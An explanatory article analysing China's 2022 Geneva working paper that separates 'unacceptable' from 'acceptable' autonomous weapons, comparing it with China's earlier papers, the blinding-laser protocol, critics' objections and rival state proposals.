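# China's 2022 distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons

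## The Geneva talks and China's position before 2022

In July 2022 China proposed to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) calls a weapon unacceptable if it has all five of these characteristics: it is lethal, operates without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns on its own in ways that people did not expect. Critics doubt that any armed force would want such a weapon, so the main dispute about the paper is whether the ban would forbid anything of military use.

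### Autonomous weapons and existing law

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This wording derives from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, treats as the natural starting point for a definition, whatever its flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the international discussions have no universally accepted definition.

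Part of the difficulty is that autonomy comes in degrees and is not new. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *What are LAWS?*, counts land mines among weapons with autonomous functions, because a mine triggers itself once armed. Its other examples are missile defence systems that detect and engage targets by themselves, and loitering munitions, which first appeared in the 1980s. Loitering munitions are drones with a built-in warhead that wait over an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. None of these weapons needs artificial intelligence, since fixed instructions can be enough, but AI allows a weapon to derive its behaviour from data and adjust it to circumstances.

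Participants in the Geneva talks call their subject lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The word "lethal" is contested. Boulanin omits it in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and on its effects, not on its design.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military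 target is therefore unlawful even without a new treaty, a point Wyatt makes about one of the items on China's list. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined it, including China, to review the legality of each new weapon. States conduct these reviews themselves and disclose little about them.

In 2019 the states in the talks endorsed eleven guiding principles, which a working paper by the United States and five allies restates (United Nations, 2022). The first is that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". The second is that humans must retain responsibility, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The states had not agreed on whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

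### The convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

Governments discuss that question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The issue came to the CCW from the Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls pressing governments to move the issue to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up under the CCW.

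Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced them. Any interested state may attend the GGE, along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session.

The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), says this effectively gives every state a veto. A government that dislikes a proposal can block it without winning a vote or finding allies, or bargain it down before letting it through. A ban therefore needs the consent of the powers most likely to build the weapons. In 2021, Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of a draft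 report on which many delegations had spent the year, and the chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, could only issue the text as a summary under his own responsibility. Sixteen states then condemned the abuse of the consensus practice in a joint statement that, Boulanin writes, was aimed at Russia without naming it.

By 2022 most states agreed on a two-tier approach to new rules, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and place limits and requirements on the rest. States could support this approach without agreeing on where the line between the tiers falls or whether the rules would be legally binding. A government could therefore endorse it and still want to prohibit almost no autonomous weapons.

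### China's papers from 2016 to 2021

China's first substantial statement was much more hostile to autonomous weapons than its later ones. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, said they were incapable of proportionate decisions, and expected it to be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also argued that they would lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent. China did not think national weapons reviews would solve these problems, because the reviews vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, "similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons". CCW states adopted that protocol in 1995, and it forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

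The same paper did not define the weapons that the protocol would cover. China wanted agreement on definition and scope before anything else, and it dismissed "meaningful human control", the test that campaigners favoured, as too vague to replace a strict account of the human role. China firmly supported a treaty, but the treaty's scope depended on a definition that nobody yet had. China was not alone in that support. Acheson (2017) reports in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that a majority of states at the group's first session in November 2017 saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

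China offered a definition in April 2018, in a working paper for a session whose first agenda item was how to characterise LAWS. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes its five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, "impossibility for termination", "indiscriminate effect" and "evolution". The same five reappear in 2022, but in 2018 China used them to define the whole subject of the talks. A weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS and fell outside the group's work.

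Kania observed that China's description would exclude a highly autonomous weapon that had some limited human involvement and could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It would also exclude one with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. Wyatt gives the example of the Phalanx, a close-in defence gun that operates autonomously but that a human overseer can override. The Chinese military's own vocabulary was far broader. Its 2011 dictionary, cited by Kania, defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, with no requirement that it be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

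Several items on China's list were under discussion at the talks. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations debated whether lethality was essential, whether a weapon with a "stop button" or manual override belonged in the talks, and whether a machine's capacity to teach itself new behaviour should count. They left all three questions for later. China was therefore not alone in raising such features, but it was unusual in requiring all of them.

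In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) judged that the result "sets an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. According to a passage reproduced in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates they interviewed rejected the word "narrow", arguing that technology was moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist.

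The April paper also dropped the call for a protocol. Kania reports that it instead referred to "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and warned against prejudging outcomes in ways that might impede the development of AI. Then, on 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to endorse a ban publicly. The other four, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, had all rejected negotiations on new law that week.

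The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China onto its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew that week from 22 to 26. The campaign had asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, and the delegation said only use. Wareham notes that China therefore did not support a prohibition on development or production. On the same day, according to Kania, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to test advances in fully autonomous drone swarms.

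The restriction to use was less of a retreat than it may look, because China's 2016 paper had already referred to a protocol on "the use of LAWS", and the blinding-laser protocol it took as a model does not ban development or production either. The definition narrowed the offer more. If the delegation meant by "fully autonomous" weapons those described in its paper days earlier, it was offering to give up using machines that kill regardless of target and that their owners cannot switch off.

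China presented its next paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), at the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021. The paper covers military AI as a whole and neither defines LAWS nor proposes banning them. The South China Morning Post reported that China's envoy, presenting it in Geneva, also called for more oversight to reduce the risk of proliferation. Much of the text is general. It calls on states to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage and on rich countries to help poorer ones govern the technology.

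The document is more specific in a few places. It says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and calls for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also says that states should show restraint in research and development, build human-machine interaction into a weapon's whole life cycle, train operators, and apply "tiered and categorized regulation". The ministry did not say which weapons belonged in which tier.

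### From a definition to a category

The 2022 paper combines these two earlier texts. Its unacceptable weapons are the LAWS described in April 2018, and its acceptable weapons are those that meet the conditions set out in December 2021. Readers can easily check the first match by comparing the five characteristics in the 2022 paper with the passages that Kania and Wyatt quote from the 2018 paper.

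| Characteristic | April 2018: what a LAWS is | July 2022: what an unacceptable system is |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient payload" and lethal means | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" |
| Autonomy | no "human intervention and control" throughout a task | the same |
| Termination | "no way to terminate the device" | "no way to terminate the operation" |
| Indiscriminateness | "indiscriminate effect": kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | "indiscriminate killing": otherwise the same |
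| Evolution | learns and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations" | learns and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations" |

The differences are slight, and some may only reflect translators' choices. The larger change is in what the list defines. A weapon that people could switch off fell outside the talks in 2018 but inside them in 2022, because China now described the subject much more loosely, as autonomous platforms carrying a lethal payload, and used the five characteristics only to identify which weapons to prohibit. Other weapons went into the new acceptable category if they stayed under human control, could be suspended and complied with IHL. Here China plainly borrowed four ideas from 2021: suspension at any time, self-restraint in research, interaction across the life cycle and "tiered and categorized regulation".

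Between 2018 and 2022, China became willing to discuss a wider range of weapons but did not add to the list of those it would ban. It left each state to choose its own measures for the acceptable ones. In 2022 China also cited the blinding-laser protocol as a model again, after leaving it out of its 2018 and 2021 papers. It wrote of prohibiting the unacceptable weapons themselves, without the words that had limited its 2018 offer to a ban on their use.

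China's 2022 position differs more from the one it took in 2016. It argued then that LAWS, which it had not yet defined, could not make proportionate decisions. In 2022 it said that weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" could comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution as long as they remained under human control.

### The sessions of 2022

The paper arrived at a bad moment for the talks. The group's first session of the year opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day meeting, delegates were still arguing over whether and how to proceed. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then made the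 session informal, so the normal rules of procedure did not apply. This allowed states to discuss the written proposals they already had, while the Russian delegation stayed mostly silent.

A formal session followed from 25 to 29 July, and more proposals had come in. The list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* ends with four: China's paper, one from seven European states, one from a group that included Argentina and the Philippines, and one from Russia. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute, adds these four and a fifth from Chile and Mexico to the proposals in its July 2022 edition. The unofficial English translation supplied by China (2022) is dated July, and the UN issued its own version on 9 August, after the session.

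Coalitions submitted most of the year's ten working papers, and only China, Britain and Russia submitted one alone. Britain and Russia started from the premise that existing law is sufficient. Boulanin instead places China among the states that wanted new limits, in the group that argued for two tiers but did not expressly call for a binding instrument. This slightly understates China's position, since China did suggest that states "could consider" working towards a "legal instrument" for the unacceptable weapons.

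The group had little time to discuss such distinctions at its July session. Russia, at times with support from Cuba and India, spent much of the session on procedure, including the right of campaign groups to take part. The chair's draft report had set out possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, but most of that language was removed before the group reached consensus. The agreed text still recommended that states "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023.

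## China's case for two categories

As in 2016, China put the definition of LAWS first, calling it the key to negotiating any practical controls. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, and China expected that broader talks would produce more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. It wanted the group to concentrate on weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities". It added that the CCW was not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

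### Why China opposed a general ban

China's main argument concerns the "killing chain", its term for the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to an attack. A machine can carry out some of these steps and people the rest. China argued that autonomy at certain steps does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition or restriction could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

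Air defence is the best case for this argument. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) points out that a machine can go through the same four steps much faster than any human, which is why armed forces want autonomy for detecting and targeting high-speed projectiles. A crew that had to approve every step might respond too late to an incoming missile, and a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea puts few civilians at risk. China listed other military reasons for autonomy, saying that it makes forces less dependent on people and outside resources, helps weapons adapt to complex surroundings, and improves their chances of survival.

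The argument works against a ban on all military autonomy, but few governments in Geneva wanted one. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots observed that the proposals then before the group widely treated the subject as autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. That covers only the later links of the killing chain. Autonomy can be harmless in observation and still be dangerous in the decision to attack. China's boundary is also a little unclear, because China lists reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside the killing chain but includes observation as one of the chain's links. Presumably it meant to separate general intelligence gathering from observation that leads directly to an attack.

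The other, practical half of the case is that a ban on the few weapons nobody would defend has a better chance of being adopted under the consensus rule than a broad one. China also wanted the group to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons for use against equipment and those for use against people. It expected these distinctions to make the discussion more accurate and progress easier.

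### The five characteristics

Lethality depends on a weapon's payload rather than its intended target, so a munition built to destroy equipment can still be lethal. China does not specify how large a payload must be to count as lethal.

China defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task", so a single human decision during the task would take a weapon outside the definition. China did not specify when a task begins. If it begins with the decision to launch, almost no weapon qualifies, because a person makes that decision and usually specifies what the weapon should look for. If it begins after launch, many existing weapons that guide themselves to a target would qualify.

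"Impossibility for termination" is not unusual by itself, since nobody can call back a fired artillery shell either. China's wording leaves unclear whether the term covers a drone whose abort command fails when an enemy jams the radio link, or a munition that nobody can stop but that shuts itself down after an hour.

China describes a weapon that kills indiscriminately, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is more extreme than a weapon that is meant to attack military lorries but sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for one.

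Evolution, or learning beyond what people expected, requires more than machine learning. Developers can train a target-recognition program in advance and then freeze it so that it learns nothing in the field. A weapon that adapts in the field would also fall outside the definition if it adapted only in ways its designers had foreseen. China acknowledged that some of this needed more work, and encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" because the technology was still developing.

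### Whether a weapon must have all five

China introduces the list in paragraph 11 with the words "include but not limited to", which could mean that the five characteristics are examples and that fewer might be enough to make a weapon unacceptable. Paragraph 12, however, describes weapons "with all of the five characteristics" as clearly "anti-human" and proposes a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". Read strictly, paragraph 12 supports a ban on weapons with all five but does not rule out a ban on a weapon with four.

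On 25 July 2022, the first day of the July session, Canada's delegation asked about the emphasis on lethality, which it thought could allow the production and use of non-lethal weapons. According to Acheson, China insisted that the five features had to be considered together, so it saw no problem with including lethality. The criteria are therefore cumulative, and Gerald Mako reads them the same way in his article for the Lieber Institute.

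China's answer clarified the proposal but did not address Canada's concern. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban does not cover one with a non-lethal payload, however uncontrollable it is. The answer would have better suited a concern that the ban might condemn weapons merely for being lethal. Russia's paper also covered only lethal weapons, and Russia defended this limit as reflecting the group's mandate. Venezuela objected that non-lethal weapons need regulation too, because states cannot eliminate the risk that someone will use them indiscriminately.

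China did not indicate in its paper whether the phrase "not limited to" was meant to narrow or widen the ban. Chinese experts kept the phrase in *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, where unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. On that wording, a weapon might need further characteristics before states prohibited it. Adding a sixth characteristic to a cumulative list makes the ban narrower. The ban would become wider only if states adopted the new characteristic as a separate ground for prohibition.

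### The tests for an acceptable weapon

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but humans must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with IHL.

Human control is the vaguest of these. China explains it as use in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner", and mentions suspension and compliance with IHL in the same sentence, as if these were part of control. China's explanation does not require a person to approve each target. The CISS glossary explains "meaningful human control" more strictly, as human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying a target and before carrying out a strike. It also notes that the phrase is not an official military term, and China did not use it in the 2022 paper.

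The suspension test looks much stricter. Taken literally, "at any time" rules out a missile that nobody can divert in its last seconds of flight, or a drone that has lost contact with its operators. China may not have meant the phrase literally, but it made no exceptions.

Compliance with IHL depends on how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. A munition that attacks any large vehicle it detects might be lawful against a tank column in an empty desert but unlawful on a road full of refugees. Such cases are difficult for any scheme that sorts weapons into fixed categories. China partly allowed for this by asking for regulation that varies with the scenario and the degree of autonomy.

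For acceptable weapons, China repeated its 2021 call for "tiered and categorized regulation", again without naming the tiers. Its earlier distinctions suggest that a state could, for example, supervise a drone that attacks people more closely than a defensive gun that fires only at missiles. China wanted each country to choose its own measures and how to implement them, taking into account the weapon's characteristics, the nature of modern combat and the complexity of the environment. Countries could learn from one another through case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice, but China proposed no common minimum standard, reporting duty or inspection.

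One reason to leave such choices to governments is that rules for a ship's gun would not suit an underwater drone. Another is that armed forces seldom reveal enough about their weapons for outsiders to write detailed rules. But other states would have no way of knowing how strict a government's rules were, or whether its forces followed them.

China uses firmer wording for personnel, saying that people who develop or use these weapons "must" receive comprehensive and systematic training and observe ethics and the relevant laws. It also suggested that the international community could draw up ethical norms as a priority, to guide countries towards shared values such as peace, fairness and freedom. Countries would also observe "national or regional ethical norms", so their standards might differ here too.

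### Weapons in neither category

The two categories do not cover every weapon. A weapon that lacks at least one of the five characteristics and fails at least one of the tests is in neither. No weapon can be in both, because a weapon with all five characteristics fails every test.

Many possible weapons fall between the two categories. If the discussion is limited to weapons with a lethal payload, as China wished, each of the other four characteristics can be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations. Only the combination with all four present is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, open to suspension and able to respect the rule of distinction, so it must lack three of the four characteristics, and it may or may not evolve. At most two combinations are therefore acceptable, which leaves at least thirteen in neither category. These combinations are logical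 possibilities, and some may never exist as real weapons.

At least one of them is close to a weapon that armed forces already have. Israel Aerospace Industries, in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), describes its Harpy loitering munition as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, explain that Harpy flies to a chosen area, looks for radio frequencies that its users have specified, and can home in on a matching signal without immediate supervision. It can stay in the air for nine hours. The manufacturer has developed a datalink for it. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, caution that it is unclear whether any force has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode. They add that most loitering munitions are advertised with an option to abort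 the strike.

A simpler munition could hunt radars in the same way but would not learn and would have no datalink, so nobody could recall it after launch. China has not classified such a weapon. The table is an inference from the wording of China's paper.

| China's condition | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Present: it carries an explosive warhead |
| Autonomy | Present, if the task begins after launch |
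| Impossibility for termination | Present: nobody can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | Absent: it attacks only the radar signals its users specified |
| Evolution | Absent: it does not learn |
| Always under human control | Fails after launch |
| Suspension at any time | Fails |
| Compliance with IHL | Depends on where and when its users launch it |

The munition falls into neither category because it has only three of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and fails the suspension test for an acceptable one. The proposal to prohibit one category and regulate the other therefore does not cover it. Existing law would still govern its use, and a commander who sent it over a city where civilian radars used similar frequencies could break the rules of distinction and precaution.

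States could close the gap in opposite ways. They could require every weapon outside the ban to pass the three tests, which would make the munition illegal until it had a means of suspension. The proposal would then be far stricter than it appears from the list of five. Or they could count every weapon outside the ban as acceptable, in which case failing a test would have only the consequences each government chose to impose.

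China did not choose between these readings. It said only that its classification would not hamper further discussion of the definition, so it may have expected later talks to deal with such cases. There is some reason to doubt that it intended the strict reading. Watts and Bode list China among the users of Harpy, and it would be surprising if China had proposed to outlaw a weapon so similar to one it had bought without mentioning the purchase.

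### The blinding-laser model

China modelled the prohibition itself on the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer only of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether or not the victim wears glasses or contact lenses. Armed forces may still use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and disable optical equipment. Blinding someone incidentally through these uses does not violate the protocol, but states must take feasible precautions against it, including training.

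The history of that protocol supports China's belief that narrow bans are easier to agree on. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In January 1995 the United States was the only state at the preparatory talks to oppose having a protocol at all. Britain and France did not oppose one but feared that soldiers using ordinary lasers might be accused of deliberate blinding. In September the US Defense Department announced that it prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations on them, while stressing that other lasers were vital to its forces. The negotiators based their definition largely on the American wording. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four states objected that this would require verification, and the proposal failed.

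China had taken no position on the protocol before the conference. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco had been marketing a portable laser that could, according to its sales leaflet, "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. At the talks, the Chinese delegation was ready to negotiate and wanted a stricter text on one point. It opposed a German draft that would have prohibited ordering the use of lasers to blind, because the draft would not cover a soldier who used a laser this way on his own initiative. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* records that China afterwards welcomed the protocol as the first time an inhumane weapon had been prohibited before anyone used it.

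The ban has held up well. Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had used such lasers in armed conflict, and 110 states had joined the protocol by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Military and civilian laser technology has continued to develop, which Human Rights Watch cites as evidence that banning one use of a technology need not hinder its other uses. The organisation drew a much broader conclusion from this than China did, and wanted a ban on all weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

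Crootof thought the comparison with blinding lasers was a poor argument for such a broad ban. When states banned those lasers in 1995, they knew exactly what they were giving up, and they had substitutes, such as lasers that dazzle temporarily. Autonomous weapons are a broad and useful class, and in some situations no human can do the same job. China's proposal avoids much of this criticism because it would not ban the useful weapons. It also targets weapons that kill indiscriminately, and Crootof lists being inherently indiscriminate as one feature that makes a weapon easier to ban successfully.

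Other features on her list are harder for China to satisfy. A successful ban usually has a clear scope, concerns a weapon whose effects people understand, and allows others to identify violations. China itself considered the criteria for autonomy and evolution unfinished. Nobody can fully know in advance the effects of a weapon that develops beyond human expectations. An inspector examining a captured drone might struggle to tell from the hardware whether its software could learn in this way, or whether the drone had ever accepted a command to stop.

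The two prohibitions also differ in how easily a manufacturer can avoid them. In 1995 the negotiators disagreed about the word "specifically". France understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding laser with a second purpose. The Red Cross delegate pressed them to clarify the word, and Doswald-Beck recounts that they agreed to cover lasers with blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Adding another use therefore does not make a blinding laser lawful. China's ban, however, covers only weapons that meet every one of its criteria, so a manufacturer could exempt an otherwise unacceptable weapon by adding a stop command.

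The laser protocol also concerned weapons that were close to production. Besides Norinco's device, an American rifle-mounted system could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. The US Army was due to receive it in 1995 but cancelled the programme that October. China's 2022 paper does not identify any existing or planned weapon that its own ban would stop.

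## Where critics and other governments would draw the line

Critics of the paper think a weapon that fits its definition of unacceptable would be hard to find, because no armed force has a reason to build one. A weapon that kills regardless of its target can kill the soldiers who launched it. If nobody can stop it, its owners cannot call it off when the enemy surrenders or they realise they sent it to the wrong place. If it also develops in ways its makers did not expect, commanders cannot plan around it. A state that renounced such a weapon would give up nothing it wanted and could go on building other autonomous weapons.

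### A nearly empty category

Kania made an early version of this argument in April 2018, when China's definition of LAWS already excluded any weapon with a little human involvement or a shutdown failsafe. Kania wrote that a ban on the remaining weapons could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimise others, including fully autonomous weapons that lacked some of the five characteristics. On this view, the ban might even do harm, because a government could cite it as evidence that its own weapons were acceptable.

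Kania also thought the Chinese military was unlikely to send fully autonomous "killer robots" into battle, because AI was still too immature and brittle for that to be an advantage and because Chinese commanders put centralised control first. They hesitated to give even their human subordinates much independence. The point about immature technology has weakened since 2018. Gerald Mako notes in an article for the Lieber Institute that armed forces have used AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions in recent wars. But better AI does not give commanders a reason to want a weapon that attacks without distinguishing between targets.

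There may be exceptions. A government facing defeat might threaten its enemies with an unstoppable weapon because nobody could recall it, and an armed group that wants to kill civilians might not care whether a weapon can tell them from combatants. A desperate government would probably ignore the ban, and armed groups do not sign CCW protocols. If the ban covered transfers, as the blinding-laser protocol does, it could still make the weapons harder for such groups to buy.

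China kept its 2022 criteria in its contributions to the talks through 2025. In March 2026 Mako called the line "remarkably narrow" and the position comfortable for China, with little risk. Mako is concerned about the weapons just outside the ban, which might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality in complex surroundings, especially where clutter or rapid change makes their behaviour harder to predict. China's position formally addresses this by requiring acceptable weapons to comply with IHL, but each state would judge its own weapons, in reviews that outsiders seldom see.

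### Responsibility just short of the threshold

IHL requires commanders to answer for violations of distinction and proportionality. Mako also argues that it becomes much harder to determine who is accountable when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous and relies on what China calls "appropriate" human involvement.

Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones that choose their own targets, and has ten seconds to cancel each attack. One drone hits a bus. The operator can say that ten seconds was too short, the commander that an operator was supervising, and the manufacturer that the drone performed as it had in tests. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can control is more clearly to blame. China's ban would therefore cover the case where responsibility is easier to assign and leave the harder cases to national rules.

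This problem affects any scheme that permits supervised autonomous weapons, and governments disagreed about it in July 2022. According to Acheson, Russia argued that the individual who decides to use the weapon is responsible. Cuba replied that a state remains responsible for what people under its jurisdiction do, even if they act against its wishes. Under Cuba's approach, the victims' government could hold the other state to account without first identifying a guilty individual, but it would still be unclear whether the operator or the commander should stand trial.

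### Existing law and human expectations

Another objection is that the ban would repeat existing law. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a proposal by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, includes the rule that nobody may use a weapon that is "inherently indiscriminate". UNIDIR found that all the 2022 proposals agreed that states must not develop or use weapons that are incapable of complying with IHL. They disagreed about whether this required a new law. A machine that kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" is surely unlawful already, and China's other four conditions only reduce the number of unlawful weapons the ban would cover.

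On 27 July, Ireland criticised bans that cover only weapons that are already illegal. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Ireland thought it very useful to start by prohibiting systems that are "beyond the pale", but said that telling the world that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither the group's mandate nor the public. The campaign Stop Killer Robots agreed. The criticism applies at least as well to China's paper, although neither Ireland nor the campaign was commenting on it and Acheson's example of the problem is a European proposal.

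There is still a case for a specific ban. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), a statement made after the July session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recalls that states created the CCW because the general principles of IHL had not always been enough to prevent severe harm from particular weapons. A treaty can also prohibit the production and sale of a weapon more clearly than rules about conduct in battle do. China did not list the activities its ban would prohibit, so it is uncertain how much the ban would add in this way.

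The fifth characteristic, learning "in a degree exceeding human expectations", has no measure, and China does not specify whose expectations count. A programmer might expect a drone to invent new search patterns that surprise its operator. Testing does not solve the problem either, because testers can report only behaviour they have seen or foreseen, which is then no longer unexpected. A government could therefore deny that its weapon had this characteristic until the weapon did something in battle that nobody had expected, and that denial alone would be enough to keep the weapon outside the ban.

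Other tests are imprecise too. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, but it does not say how much is sufficient. The main difference is that doubt about what a weapon will do counts against the weapon under the ICRC's test and in its favour under China's, because China's ban applies only once someone has shown that the machine's learning exceeds expectations.

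### The replies

In reply to the charge that China's category of unacceptable weapons is too narrow, Chinese delegates told Qiao-Franco and Bode that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. They may well be right, but lack of oversight is only one of the five characteristics. A drone that nobody supervises can still be built to attack only tanks and to shut itself down after an hour. To answer the objection, the delegates would need to explain why anyone would want all five characteristics in one weapon.

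Nigeria shares China's concern about weapons that learn. It warned at the July session that autonomous weapons might be capable of "self-evolution", which would hinder human control. But this concern does not imply that learning should matter only in a weapon that is also unstoppable and indiscriminate.

China's request for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution also partly addresses the objection that its terms are hard to measure. States could, for example, ask whether a weapon's software can change after its legal review, which an engineer could check more easily than whether the weapon exceeds human expectations. This criterion would make the ban clearer, but the ban would not cover many more weapons unless states also dropped the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics.

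### The other lines proposed in 2022

The proposal most like China's came from Europe. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) wanted to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and to regulate the rest. They reasoned that weapons incapable of complying with IHL were already prohibited in effect, and that states now had to put this into practice. They also wanted to leave room for progress in technology with civilian uses.

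The seven states' proposed ban does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or capable of learning. But the word "completely" keeps the ban narrow, because an officer who launches a weapon under orders is part of a chain of command. The ban might therefore cover almost as few weapons as China's.

The seven governments were much more specific about the weapons they would permit. People would need enough assurance that a weapon would behave foreseeably, and would set limits on where and for how long it could operate. They would also have to approve any substantial change to its mission, and be able to deactivate it when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". China's suspension test has no such exception, so its wording is stricter on this point. The seven also wanted procedures for reporting and investigating violations, which China did not propose. These procedures would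 help with the problem of responsibility that Mako describes.

Argentina and 22 other states (2022), among them Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". A weapon that failed either test would be banned. They argued for this because humans must make decisions about the use of force and remain accountable for them. They considered weapons that select and engage targets without any human control unlawful, and ethically questionable on grounds of human dignity. For other autonomous weapons, they suggested limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with the means to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

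Some of these governments went further in separate papers, which UNIDIR summarises. A group including Argentina and the Philippines drafted a complete CCW protocol, under which states would report every year on their compliance. Chile and Mexico argued that existing law is insufficient because it was written on the assumption that a human would make value judgements when using force. They also opposed leaving regulation to national measures, because these would differ from country to country. This second objection is a direct argument against China's second category, although they did not present it as one.

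The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that apply force to people. It wanted legal restrictions on all the others. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "generalized target profile", so its user does not choose the particular person or object it hits. This loss of human judgement is the basis of the ICRC's concern. For example, it is unlawful to attack a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded, but a sensor could easily miss the surrender or the wound.

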